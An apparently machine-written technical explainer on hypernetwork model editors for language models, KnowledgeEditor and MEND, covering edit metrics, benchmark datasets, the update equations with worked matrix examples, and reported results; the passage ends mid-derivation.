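# Hypernetwork editors that turn fine-tuning gradients into targeted weight changes: KnowledgeEditor, MEND and their successors

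## Editing a model with a trained editor: the problem, the terms and the tests

Model editing changes what a trained neural network outputs for one input, and for inputs with the same meaning, without retraining the network or disturbing its other outputs. A hypernetwork editor is a second, smaller neural network that makes this change. It takes the gradient that ordinary training on one correction would produce and outputs a change to the weights of the first network, called the base model. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, April 2021) introduced this approach for language models with KnowledgeEditor. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, October 2021) followed with MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition).

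An example from the MEND paper illustrates three requirements for an edit. A language model from 2019 answers "Theresa May" to the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", but by 2021 the answer should be "Boris Johnson". The editor receives that question and the new answer. After the edit, the model should give the new answer to the same question (reliability) and to "Who is the UK PM?", a wording the editor never received (generality). Its answer to "What team does Messi play for?" should not change (locality). Mitchell and colleagues used MEND to make this edit to T5-small, a small question-answering model, which answered "Theresa May" to both wordings before the edit and "Boris Johnson" to both afterwards.

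### Why fine-tuning on one example is not enough

A language model turns its input into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers. Much of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices, which are tables of numbers, called weights, learned in training. In some large models of 2021, a matrix had about 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million weights. The name of the prime minister is not stored in any single weight, and the matrices that help produce it also help produce the answer about Messi.

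Training works by lowering a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the desired one. For an edit input $x_e$ with desired output $y_e$, both papers start from

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y_e \mid x_e),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. If the model gives "Boris Johnson" a probability of 1 per cent, the loss is about 4.6; at 90 per cent it is about 0.1. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ has one entry for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, and in its simplest form it takes small steps against the gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$, with a step size $\alpha$. To correct a single answer one repeats the step until the output changes. Both papers cap this at 100 steps when they use fine-tuning as a baseline.

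With only one example, the procedure tends to overfit, so the model learns the sentence but not the fact behind it. Many weight changes would raise the probability of "Boris Johnson" after that exact question, but the loss does not favour those that carry over to other wordings, such as "Who is the UK PM?", or leave other answers, such as the one about Messi, unchanged.

De Cao and colleagues measured both kinds of failure. On a fact-checking task, fine-tuning only the first layer of the model corrected every edited claim and preserved 99.4 per cent of the other predictions, but the correction carried over to only 42 per cent of the rewordings. When they fine-tuned all layers, the correction carried over to 96 per cent of the rewordings, but only 87 per cent of the other predictions were preserved. On question answering, fine-tuning all layers corrected every edited answer but preserved only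 68 per cent of the model's other answers.

Two obvious fixes help only in part. The first, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2020, is to limit how far any weight can move from its old value. In the question-answering test, this raised the share of preserved answers from 68 to 96 per cent, but only 81 per cent of the edits then succeeded. The second is to keep training on other data during the edit and penalise changed outputs there, which requires the original training data at the moment of editing. When Mitchell and colleagues tried this on distilGPT-2, a small text generator, the side effects shrank to about a sixteenth of their former size, but the success rate dropped from 29 to 17 per cent.

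Fine-tuning can still work well in some cases. On question answering with a small model, Mitchell and colleagues found that it succeeded on 96 per cent of edits and their rewordings, against 98 per cent for MEND, with almost no measured loss elsewhere. How poorly fine-tuning appears to perform depends on the task, which layers are tuned and, to a surprising degree, how the damage is measured.

### Measuring an edit

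Edit success combines reliability and generality in one number. Write $N(x_e, y_e)$ for the set of rewordings of the edit, each with its correct new output, and $\theta_e$ for the weights after the edit. Then

$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathbb{E}_{(x', y') \sim N(x_e, y_e) \cup \{(x_e, y_e)\}} \; \mathbb{1}\left\{\arg\max_y \, p_{\theta_e}(y \mid x') = y'\right\}.$$

The term in braces is 1 if the edited model's most probable output is the new one and 0 otherwise, and the formula averages this over the edit and its rewordings. Suppose the only rewording is "Who is the UK PM?". A model that answers the original question correctly but still gives Theresa May for the rewording scores 0.5. A model that gets only the rewording right also scores 0.5, so the average alone doesn't show which property failed.

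For locality, Mitchell and colleagues start from the difference between the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, on inputs $x_{\mathrm{loc}}$ that have nothing to do with it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_{\mathrm{loc}}} \; \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}})\right).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another; it is zero when the two are identical. Their results tables give a coarser figure, the drawdown, which is the fall in accuracy on other data, $\mathrm{Acc}(\theta) - \mathrm{Acc}(\theta_e)$, or for text generators the rise in perplexity, $\mathrm{PPL}(\theta_e) - \mathrm{PPL}(\theta)$. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), so it is lower for models that predict text well.

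Drawdown can miss many unwanted changes to a model's other answers. De Cao and colleagues measure both retain accuracy, the share of other predictions that stay the same, and performance deterioration, the relative fall in task accuracy, $1 - \mathrm{Acc}(\theta_e)/\mathrm{Acc}(\theta)$. In the question-answering test above, fine-tuning all layers changed about a third of the other answers, yet deterioration was only 4.5 per cent. Their model answered only 22.1 per cent of the questions correctly before editing, and when an edit replaces one wrong answer with another, retain accuracy falls but task accuracy does not change. A drawdown near zero therefore means that the model is about as accurate as before, which is a weaker condition than strict locality.

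The choice of unrelated inputs also matters. A question drawn at random usually has very little to do with the edit, so an editor can pass a test made of such questions and still spoil the answers to closely related ones. After Mitchell and colleagues corrected T5-small's answer about the president of Mexico, the model named the same man as vice president. They attribute this to locality examples that were too easy.

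Papers use different names for these measures. De Cao and colleagues use "generality" for a different property, the ability to edit a model that has not been prepared for editing. The table compares their terms with those of MEND and *ALOE* (2026), a paper on a different kind of editor that includes MEND among its baselines.

| What is measured | De Cao and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues | *ALOE* |
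| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New output on the edit itself | success rate | reliability, part of edit success | efficacy |
| New output on rewordings | equivalence accuracy | generality, part of edit success | generalization |
| Same output on unrelated inputs | retain accuracy | locality | locality |
| Loss of performance on other data | performance deterioration | drawdown | – |

None of these tests covers what follows from a new fact. If a model is edited to record that Boris Johnson is prime minister, it should also answer that he is not a private citizen. Mitchell and colleagues give this as an example of what their tests leave out. This report calls the spread of an edit to its consequences "propagation"; Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call it "portability" in their survey, *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. They score it like generality, as the share of correct answers,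 but on questions that need a step of reasoning from the edit.

### Learning the update rule

Fine-tuning applies the same fixed rule to every correction. A hypernetwork editor instead learns a rule from examples of good corrections. Learning a learning procedure in this way is called meta-learning. The learned procedure here is a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network or, in this case, a change $\Delta\theta$ to them. The edited model has weights $\theta_e = \theta + \Delta\theta$.

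The editor has its own weights, $\phi$, which are learned from training examples. Each example pairs an edit with a rewording and an unrelated input. The editor sees only the edit and proposes a weight change, which is applied to a copy of the base model. The copy then answers the reworded and unrelated questions, and training adjusts $\phi$ so that the reworded question gets the new answer and the unrelated one keeps its original answer. Each example starts from the original base model. The two terms missing from the fine-tuning loss, the one for "Who is the UK PM?" and the one for Messi, are therefore used while training the editor, and a user later supplies only the question and its new answer. Computing the weight change then takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, as *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) describes for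 MEND.

The idea of learning to edit is older than either editor. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, kept gradient descent as the rule and trained the base model itself so that the rule would work well on it. Their objective was

$$L_{\mathrm{base}}(\theta) + c_{\mathrm{edit}}\, L_{\mathrm{edit}}(\theta) + c_{\mathrm{loc}}\, L_{\mathrm{loc}}(\theta).$$

$L_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the ordinary task loss. $L_{\mathrm{edit}}$ is positive if a practice edit still fails after a set number of gradient steps, and $L_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after those steps. They tested this on an image classifier with 1,000 edits, each of which gave a test image a random and probably wrong label. After ordinary training, one edit by plain gradient descent shifted the error rate on the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points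 on average. After editable training, the shift was 1.42 points, and the error rate before any edit was almost unchanged (6.34 per cent against 6.3). In their best configuration, making $c_{\mathrm{loc}}$, the weight on $L_{\mathrm{loc}}$, ten times larger reduced the shift from 0.86 to 0.65 points but raised the initial error from 6.31 to 7.19 per cent.

The main drawback of editable training is that it alters the model before anyone has asked for an edit, so the model's outputs may already differ from the original's. The extra training also takes a great deal of memory for large language models. KnowledgeEditor and MEND instead train a separate editor and leave the base model frozen until an edit arrives. KnowledgeEditor reads the text of the edit and rescales the gradient, while MEND splits the gradient into two vectors and transforms those. Other methods do without such a network. ROME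 and MEMIT compute the weight change directly, and SERAC leaves the model unchanged and keeps the edits in an external memory. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) explains that SERAC uses a classifier to detect whether a query relates to a stored edit.

### The test sets

FEVER is a collection of short claims that a model must judge true or false without looking anything up. In a sample edit, the claim is "Nepal borders France" and the new verdict is true. The rewording is "Nepal is bordered by France", and the unrelated claim is that Belgium consists of three regions. De Cao and colleagues used about 105,000 claims for training and 10,000 for validation, and always set the new verdict to the opposite of the model's. Mitchell and colleagues chose it at random with equal odds. In half of their edits, the new verdict should therefore match the model's existing one, so the baseline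 for scores on their version of FEVER is an edit success of about 0.5, which an editor that did nothing would achieve.

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, contains questions about entities. One edit is "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?" with the answer South America. Its rewording asks in which continent Mount Andrews is located, and the unrelated question concerns a character from the television series *EastEnders*. People wrote rewordings for about 30 per cent of the set. For the rest, and for FEVER, De Cao and colleagues translated each input into German and back and kept only the versions on which the base model's prediction stayed the same. This filter removes rewordings that the model already treated differently, and those might well have been the harder ones. On the other hand, every method they tested scored higher on the human rewordings than on the machine-made ones,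 perhaps because some of the latter are clumsy or change the meaning.

For text generators, Mitchell and colleagues built a continuation task from Wikipedia passages, with about 68,000 edits. The input is a passage and the target is a specific ten-token continuation. One passage tells how a Thai general lost his post while his rival "was promoted to", and the target is "Deputy Attorney General. Later, he was replaced". The "rewording" is the same passage with up to half of it cut from the beginning. An edit must make the model produce the whole continuation, and the base model's most likely continuation matches the target in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. This is harder than changing a one-word verdict, but less natural, because it tests whether a model reproduces a continuation rather than whether it has learned a fact.

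Many of the target answers in these sets are deliberately false. One zsRE-style edit changes Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace from Berkeley to Addis Ababa. False targets help prevent the base model from passing the test with what it had already learned, and they let researchers produce hundreds of thousands of practice edits without first finding real errors. The targets must still be plausible, with a place replaced by a place and a person by a person, so De Cao and colleagues took them from the base model's lower-ranked answers, and the continuation task takes them from distilGPT-2. Success at such edits may not carry over to real mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues report that MEND also performed reliably with true answers to real errors, but they base this on a qualitative check and give no success rate.

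CounterFact, introduced later with ROME, consists of such false replacements. For example, an edit makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wang and colleagues note that the set also includes prompts about distinct but related subjects, which are closer to the edit than random questions are. It is still used alongside zsRE, and *ALOE* evaluates on both. RippleEdit tests whether an edit propagates to facts that depend on it. If an edit gives a person a new father, the questions also cover facts such as who the person's siblings are.

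## KnowledgeEditor: a network that reads the edit and rescales the gradient

A network that output a new value for every weight in a language model would have to be far larger than the model. De Cao and colleagues avoid this in KnowledgeEditor by starting from the fine-tuning gradient, which already holds one number per weight, and training a network to rescale it. The network's only input is the text of the question, the old answer and the new answer. For each weight matrix, it outputs a few vectors that determine how much each entry of the gradient is scaled.

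### From the text of an edit to a weight change

To change the answer to "What is the capital of Namibia?" from "Namibia" to "Windhoek", for example, the editor joins the question and both answers with separators. It passes the result through a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes text token by token from each end and updates a running summary in each direction. A small network then turns the two final summaries into a single vector of 1,024 numbers. Each weight matrix of the base model has its own five small networks, which turn this vector into four vectors, $a$, $b$, $r$ and $s$, and a single number $\eta$.

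For a matrix $W$ with $n$ rows and $k$ columns, $a$ and $r$ have $n$ entries, and $b$ and $s$ have $k$. The weight change is

$$\Delta W = \sigma(\eta)\,\bigl(M \odot \nabla_W L + B\bigr), \qquad M = \mathrm{softmax}(a)\, b^\top, \qquad B = \mathrm{softmax}(r)\, s^\top.$$

The softmax function turns a vector into positive numbers that sum to 1. Multiplying a column vector by a row vector, as in $\mathrm{softmax}(a)\, b^\top$, gives a whole matrix, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the product of the $i$-th number of the column vector and the $j$-th number of the row vector. Such a matrix has rank 1. $M$ is the mask, and the symbol $\odot$ means that each of its entries multiplies the matching entry of the gradient. $B$ is an offset, added whatever the gradient is. The factor $\sigma(\eta) = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ lies between 0 and 1 and works as a gate: if it is close to 0, the whole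 matrix stays almost as it was. (The paper prints the vector lengths the other way round, which makes no difference for square matrices.)

A 2-by-2 matrix is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let the gradient be

$$\nabla_W L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose the small networks give $\mathrm{softmax}(a) = (0.75,\ 0.25)$, $b = (-2,\ -0.4)$, $\mathrm{softmax}(r) = (0.5,\ 0.5)$, $s = (0.2,\ 0)$ and $\eta = 0$, so that the gate is 0.5. Then

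$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 & -0.3 \\ -0.5 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

$$\Delta W = 0.5 \left[ \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & 0.06 \\ -0.05 & -0.03 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \right] = \begin{pmatrix} -0.25 & 0.03 \\ 0.025 & -0.015 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of $b$ are negative here because the gradient points towards a higher loss, and the editor adds its change to the weights. A plain fine-tuning step of size 0.5 would change the same weights by −0.2, 0.1, −0.05 and −0.15. KnowledgeEditor moves the top-left weight further and the bottom-right weight much less. It moves the bottom-left weight in the opposite direction, because the offset outweighs the masked gradient there.

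A rank-1 mask can strengthen or weaken whole rows and columns, but it can't scale each weight independently. In the example, each entry in the top row of $M$ is three times the one below it, and no choice of $a$ and $b$ would keep the two diagonal entries of the gradient and cancel the other two. This restriction means the editor has far fewer numbers to produce. For each 768 by 768 matrix in BERT-base, one of the two models tested, it outputs 3,073 numbers instead of 589,824. The editor's size then grows in proportion to the base model's. It has 54 million weights for BERT-base, which has 110 million, and 67 million for BART-base, which has 139 million.

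KnowledgeEditor computes the weight change from both the text of the edit and the gradient. The mask, offset and gate depend only on the text, which consists of the question, the old answer and the new answer. The gradient enters only in the last multiplication. In preliminary experiments, De Cao and colleagues removed the gradient from the formula. On fact-checking, training then took about ten times as long to reach the same accuracy. On question answering, training did not converge, and the editor never got above 75 per cent success and 50 per cent of other answers retained.

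### Training with a cap on changed outputs

De Cao and colleagues train the editor to make the edit succeed while the model's other outputs stay within a fixed distance of the originals. For each practice edit, the problem is

$$\min_\phi \sum_{x' \in P} L(\theta_e; x', y_e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x_{\mathrm{loc}} \in O} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}})\right) \le c.$$

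$P$ contains the edit input and, in one version, its rewordings. $O$ contains other inputs, and $c$ is the cap. Going through all other inputs at every training step would take too long, so training estimates the KL divergence from a random sample. A question-answering model can also give an unlimited number of answers. For BART, the estimate therefore covers only the answers found by beam search, which keeps a short list of the most probable answers while generating them.

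Solving a problem of this kind exactly is out of reach for neural networks. Lagrangian relaxation replaces it with one that gradient descent can handle,

$$\min_\phi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; L_{\mathrm{edit}} + \lambda\,(\mathrm{KL} - c),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{edit}}$ is the sum being minimised above. The editor's weights $\phi$ move to lower this expression, while the multiplier $\lambda$ moves to raise it. If the divergence is 0.3 and the cap is 0.1, the bracket is positive, so $\lambda$ grows and the damage to other outputs weighs more heavily in the next step. Once the divergence falls below 0.1, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero and training concentrates on the edit again. In the editable training of Sinitsin and colleagues, by contrast, the researcher has to choose the weight on locality in advance. The cap is still a weaker guarantee than the word suggests, since it applies to an average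 over training data and nothing enforces it when a user later makes an edit.

The cap should be as small as possible, but if it starts very small, the editor might never find a change that satisfies it. De Cao and colleagues therefore start with a loose cap and multiply it by 0.8 whenever more than 90 per cent of the edits on validation data succeed. The cap falls from 0.1 to 0.001 for fact-checking and from 0.001 to 0.00001 for question answering, which takes 21 reductions in each case.

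De Cao and colleagues also trained a version of KnowledgeEditor that caps the Euclidean (L2) length of the weight change instead of the change in outputs, as Zhu and colleagues had done for fine-tuning. On fact-checking, 99.10 per cent of this version's edits succeeded, but it retained only 45.10 per cent of the other predictions, compared with 98.14 per cent for the version with the cap on outputs. Its accuracy on the task fell from 77.1 to about 50 per cent, a relative drop of 35 per cent, which is what guessing would give on a balanced set of true and false claims. Roughly these figures would result if each edit made the model give the new verdict to every claim. That would also explain why 99 per cent of the rewordings were counted as correct.

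A cap on weights fails because the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose a matrix has two columns, and the question about Namibia reaches it as the vector (1, 0) and a question about Russia as (0, 1). Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0) gives its first column, so a large change to that column affects only the answer about Namibia, while a small change to the second column can make the answer about Russia wrong. A cap on length limits changes to both columns equally. A weight cap works better for fine-tuning, which takes small steps along the gradient and stops as soon as the answer changes. The method of Zhu and colleagues retained 94 per cent of predictions on fact-checking even when it could update all layers. A trained editor may apply any change within the cap, and if the cap applies only to weights, its training doesn't involve the other claims.

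### Results on BERT and BART

De Cao and colleagues tested the editor with BERT-base on FEVER and with BART-base on zsRE. The fine-tuning baselines could take many steps per edit, while KnowledgeEditor applied one update except where marked in the table. All figures are percentages. For zsRE, the last column gives the result for machine-made rewordings first, then the result for human ones.

| Method | FEVER: success | FEVER: retained | FEVER: rewordings | zsRE: success | zsRE: retained | zsRE: rewordings |
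| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100.0 | 99.44 | 42.24 | 98.68 | 91.43 | 89.86 / 93.59 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 86.95 | 95.58 | 100.0 | 67.55 | 97.77 / 98.84 |
| Zhu and colleagues, first layer | 100.0 | 99.44 | 40.30 | 81.44 | 92.86 | 72.63 / 78.21 |
| Zhu and colleagues, all layers | 100.0 | 94.07 | 83.30 | 80.65 | 95.56 | 76.41 / 79.38 |
| KnowledgeEditor, cap on weights | 99.10 | 45.10 | 99.01 | 99.10 | 46.66 | 97.16 / 99.24 |
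| KnowledgeEditor | 98.80 | 98.14 | 82.69 | 94.65 | 98.73 | 86.50 / 92.06 |
| with repeated updates | 100.0 | 97.78 | 81.57 | 99.23 | 97.79 | 89.51 / 96.81 |
| trained on rewordings | 98.50 | 98.55 | 95.25 | 94.12 | 98.56 | 91.20 / 94.53 |
| both | 100.0 | 98.46 | 94.65 | 99.55 | 97.68 | 93.46 / 97.10 |

KnowledgeEditor is the only method in the table that does reasonably well on every measure, though some baselines beat it on individual ones. Fine-tuning the first layer retained slightly more on FEVER, and edits made by fine-tuning all layers carried over better to rewordings on both tasks. KnowledgeEditor's advantage is clearest on zsRE, where it retained 98.73 per cent of the other answers and no baseline retained more than 95.56. On FEVER, the basic version is not far ahead of Zhu and colleagues' method when that method updates all layers, which did about as well on rewordings and retained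 four points less.

In the Namibia edit, a real example from these tests, BART gave "Namibia" as the capital before the edit and "Windhoek" afterwards, both for the original question and for "How is Namibia's capital city called?". For the capital of Russia it still answered "Moscow", with almost the same score (−0.56 against −0.55, where higher is better). Less likely answers to that question shifted a little, and "Ufa" overtook "Nashville" for second place. On fact-checking, most of the verdicts that KnowledgeEditor flipped by mistake were on claims the model was already uncertain about, so a small disturbance was enough to change them.

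On FEVER, training on rewordings raised the share of rewordings with the new verdict from 82.69 to 95.25 per cent, removing nearly three quarters of the errors on them. Success and retention hardly changed. On zsRE, it removed about a third of the errors on both machine-made and human rewordings.

Repeating the update until the answer changes, as the baselines do, raised KnowledgeEditor's success rate on zsRE from 94.65 to 99.23 per cent and lowered retention by about one point. The editor was trained only on single updates, so De Cao and colleagues suggest that training it on repeated updates might help further.

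An independent test was much less favourable to KnowledgeEditor. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) trained it on five copies of each base model and compared it with ordinary optimisers. They tuned the type of optimiser, the step size and the number of steps separately for each data set. For question answering, they changed wrong answers to correct ones, whereas De Cao and colleagues had used alternatives from the model's own list. On zsRE, plain gradient descent succeeded on 99.36 per cent of these edits and KnowledgeEditor on 84.73. Gradient descent also did better on rewordings (94.44 against 89.26) and retained slightly more of the other answers (74.73 against 71.55). On FEVER the two were nearly equal.

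Better tuning of the baseline explains only part of this reversal. Fine-tuning's retention of zsRE answers rose from 68 per cent in the original paper to 75 per cent here, but KnowledgeEditor's fell from 99 per cent to 72. One likely reason is that the editor was trained on the model's own alternative answers but now had to install correct ones. Hase and colleagues found that correct answers are harder targets, by about three points of success for an improved version of the editor. Another likely reason is that the original editor was trained on single updates but tested with repeated ones. The improved version, trained with real answers, repeated updates and a retuned objective, reached 94.29 per cent success and retained 80.48 per cent of answers. Its retention is still well below the original figure, so the 98.73 per cent in the table depends at least partly on the set-up.

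Hase and colleagues also tested whether editing one fact changed the answer to a related question. They took pairs of facts about the same person from Wikidata, such as the award a scientist received and the university she attended, and edited one fact in each pair. The other answer stayed the same in only 41 per cent of cases, both with KnowledgeEditor and with gradient descent. KnowledgeEditor retained 54 per cent of the answers to random other questions from the same set.

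### Where the weight changes fall

De Cao and colleagues let the editor change nearly all weight matrices and did nothing to encourage it to use only a few, yet its changes to BART were concentrated in a small part of the model. The largest were to the query and key matrices of self-attention, which determine how much information each token's vector takes from each of the other tokens. Changes were also largest towards the bottom of the model. The raw gradient, by contrast, is largest in the first layer of the encoder (the half that processes the question) and the last layer of the decoder (the half that writes the answer). The fine-tuning baseline changed all layers almost evenly because its optimiser, RMSProp, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which at first evens out these differences.

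From this, De Cao and colleagues suggest that the editor can be used as a probe to reveal which parts of a model control its factual answers. They call their analysis very limited and leave a proper investigation to others. They also compared the directions of the weight changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. KnowledgeEditor's changes had a similarity of only −0.018 with the gradient, against 0.451 for fine-tuning. They note that this could mean the editor had found a less damaging direction, or simply that similarities tend towards zero in a space with so many dimensions. Two versions of the editor, one trained with rewordings and one without, made their largest changes in similar places, but they moved the weights in rather different directions for the same edit, with a similarity of 0.183.

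A successful edit shows that changing certain matrices is enough to alter an answer, but not whether changing others would have worked as well. Mitchell and colleagues came close to testing this directly, though their experiments had a different purpose. They used KnowledgeEditor on the same BART model and the same questions, but allowed changes only to the feed-forward matrices, which process each token's vector separately, in the last two layers of the encoder and of the decoder. This excluded the attention matrices and the bottom layers, where the editor had previously made its largest changes. It still reached an edit success of 0.98. The location of KnowledgeEditor's changes therefore reflects this editor and how it was trained, and is only weak evidence of where a model stores facts.

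### Longer outputs and larger models

In the same tests, KnowledgeEditor did poorly on the ten-token continuation task. On distilGPT-2 its edit success was 0.25, slightly below fine-tuning at 0.29, while MEND reached 0.86. On four models of 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, KnowledgeEditor's edit success was never above 0.04.

Mitchell and colleagues hypothesize that KnowledgeEditor's output is too limited for the continuation task, where the target holds much more information. KnowledgeEditor produces one rank-1 mask and one rank-1 offset per matrix, whether the edit changes a one-word verdict or a whole phrase. MEND works with a separate piece of the gradient for each token, so its total change can have a rank of 10 or even 100. Mitchell and colleagues also think KnowledgeEditor is held back by having to learn to translate text into weight changes, which are very different kinds of data, and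 by a mask that ignores the gradient's information about which weights matter for the edit.

The mask and offset are each limited to rank 1, but the final weight change can have a higher rank. Multiplying a gradient elementwise by a rank-1 mask rescales its rows and columns, which leaves its rank unchanged if none of the scaling factors is zero. For an edit of many tokens, that rank can be well above 1. However, the editor can't treat the contributions of different tokens differently, because it applies the same row and column factors to all of them.

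Long targets cannot be the whole explanation, however, because two of the four large models were question-answering models from the T5 family, tested on zsRE edits with short answers like those KnowledgeEditor had handled well on BART. In their survey, Wang and colleagues write that hypernetworks in general cannot update large language models because of the number of parameters. This does not fit distilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, fewer than BERT-base. A rank-1 mask could in principle account for both failures, because it becomes coarser as matrices grow. The editor outputs about one number for every 190 weights in a 768 by 768 matrix, but only one for every 2,500 in a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix.

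The training settings are another possible cause. Mitchell and colleagues used the original code with a learning rate of 0.00001, a thirtieth of the rate in the KnowledgeEditor paper. That rate worked well enough for BERT and BART, with edit success of 0.95 and 0.98, but it may have suited the other models less well. Training KnowledgeEditor with higher-rank masks, and with the learning rate tuned for each model, would separate these explanations.

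## MEND: splitting the gradient into two vectors and transforming them

MEND's network takes the fine-tuning gradient as its input instead of the text of the edit, which KnowledgeEditor's network uses. The gradient's size makes it a difficult input for a network.

The gradient of a $d \times d$ weight matrix has $d^2$ entries, which is 100 million for $d = 10{,}000$. The simplest network that could transform it is a linear map, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Even if the map only has to produce a rank-1 weight change, which two vectors of length $d$ describe completely, it needs $2d^3$ weights to connect $d^2$ inputs to $2d$ outputs, or 2 trillion for this one matrix. Mitchell and colleagues also considered compressing the gradient to $r$ intermediate numbers, which lowers the count to $r(d^2 + 2d)$. With $r = 1$, that is still slightly more than the 100 million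 weights in the matrix being edited, and the map would reduce the whole gradient to a single number.

### The gradient for one token is a product of two vectors

The way out is that the 100 million entries of the gradient are not independent of one another. Take a matrix $W$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, which turns a layer input $u$ with $m$ entries into an output $v = Wu$ with $n$ entries. Each output entry is

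$$v_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, u_j.$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only through $v_i$. If $W_{ij}$ rises slightly, $v_i$ rises $u_j$ times as much, and the loss then changes at the rate $\partial L / \partial v_i$. The chain rule multiplies the two rates:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, u_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^\top.$$

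Here $\delta$ is the output gradient, the vector of all the rates $\partial L / \partial v_i$. The gradient is therefore a rank-1 matrix, and for $d = 10{,}000$ the 20,000 numbers in $u$ and $\delta$ determine all 100 million entries. This holds exactly for any loss and any later layers, since they affect only the value of $\delta$.

Obtaining the two vectors takes almost no extra computation. The forward pass through the base model computes $u$, the backward pass computes $\delta$, and ordinary training would then multiply them. The method's official code, *MEND* (Mitchell, 2022), attaches two small functions called hooks to each layer to be edited, one to save the layer input during the forward pass and one to save the output gradient during the backward pass.

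A sentence has many tokens, however, and the same matrix multiplies the vector of each one. The full gradient is the sum over tokens,

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t \delta_t u_t^\top,$$

and a sum of rank-1 matrices usually has a higher rank. If one token has $u = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (1, 0)$ and another has $u = (0, 1)$ and $\delta = (0, 1)$, the sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

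which no single pair of vectors can produce. MEND keeps the pairs apart. The editor transforms the two vectors of each token separately, and the products are added up only afterwards. An edit with 50 tokens then takes a million numbers per matrix at $d = 10{,}000$, still a hundredth of the full gradient.

Tokens of the question also contribute to this sum, even though the loss counts only the tokens of the answer. Attention carries information from the question to the answer, so a change in the vector of "UK" can change the probability of "Boris Johnson". The last layer of a text generator has no later attention step, so the gradient at its feed-forward output is zero for every token whose prediction doesn't count in the loss. The code leaves these tokens out.

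### What each vector controls

A small matrix shows what an editor gains by changing $u$ and $\delta$. Let the edit reach the layer as $u = (1, 2, 0)$, with output gradient $\delta = (0.5, -1)$. The gradient is

$$\delta u^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A fine-tuning step of size 1 subtracts this matrix from the weights, which moves the layer's output for the edit by $(-2.5, 5)$. If an unrelated question reaches the layer as $(0, 1, 0)$, the layer's output for that question moves by the second column of the weight change, $(-1, 2)$, which is two fifths as far. The answer may well change as a result.

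If the editor replaces $u$ with $(1, 0, 0)$ and leaves $\delta$ alone, the matrix to subtract becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the output for $(0, 1, 0)$ doesn't move at all. The edit has become weaker, because its own output now moves by only $(-0.5, 1)$. Making the new vector $(5, 0, 0)$ restores the full $(-2.5, 5)$ and still leaves the unrelated question untouched. It also helps with rewordings. If a rewording reaches the layer as $(1, 0, 1)$, fine-tuning moves its output by only $(-0.5, 1)$, whereas the new vector moves it by $(-2.5, 5)$, exactly as far as the edit.

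The same holds for matrices of any size. Write $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$ for the vectors the editor outputs and $\alpha$ for the step size. For an edit of one token, the output for any layer input $x$ changes by

$$\Delta W x = -\alpha\, \tilde\delta\, (\tilde u^\top x).$$

The product $\tilde u^\top x$ is a single number, so the new layer input $\tilde u$ determines which inputs the edit affects and how strongly, while the new output gradient $\tilde\delta$ determines the direction in which the output moves. Replacing $\delta$ with $(0.5, 0)$ in the example would leave the second output entry unchanged for every input. A good $\tilde u$ has a large product with the different wordings of the prime minister question and a product near zero with the Messi question.

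No nonzero $\tilde u$ can protect every unrelated input. In the example, three unrelated inputs pointing in independent directions would rule out every vector except zero, which makes no edit. Inputs to a real layer can point in thousands of independent directions, but a language model receives far more inputs than that, so the editor has to learn which ones matter most.

This view also clarifies how MEND differs from KnowledgeEditor. For a single token, KnowledgeEditor's masked gradient equals

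$$M \odot \delta u^\top = \bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(a) \odot \delta\bigr)\,\bigl(b \odot u\bigr)^\top,$$

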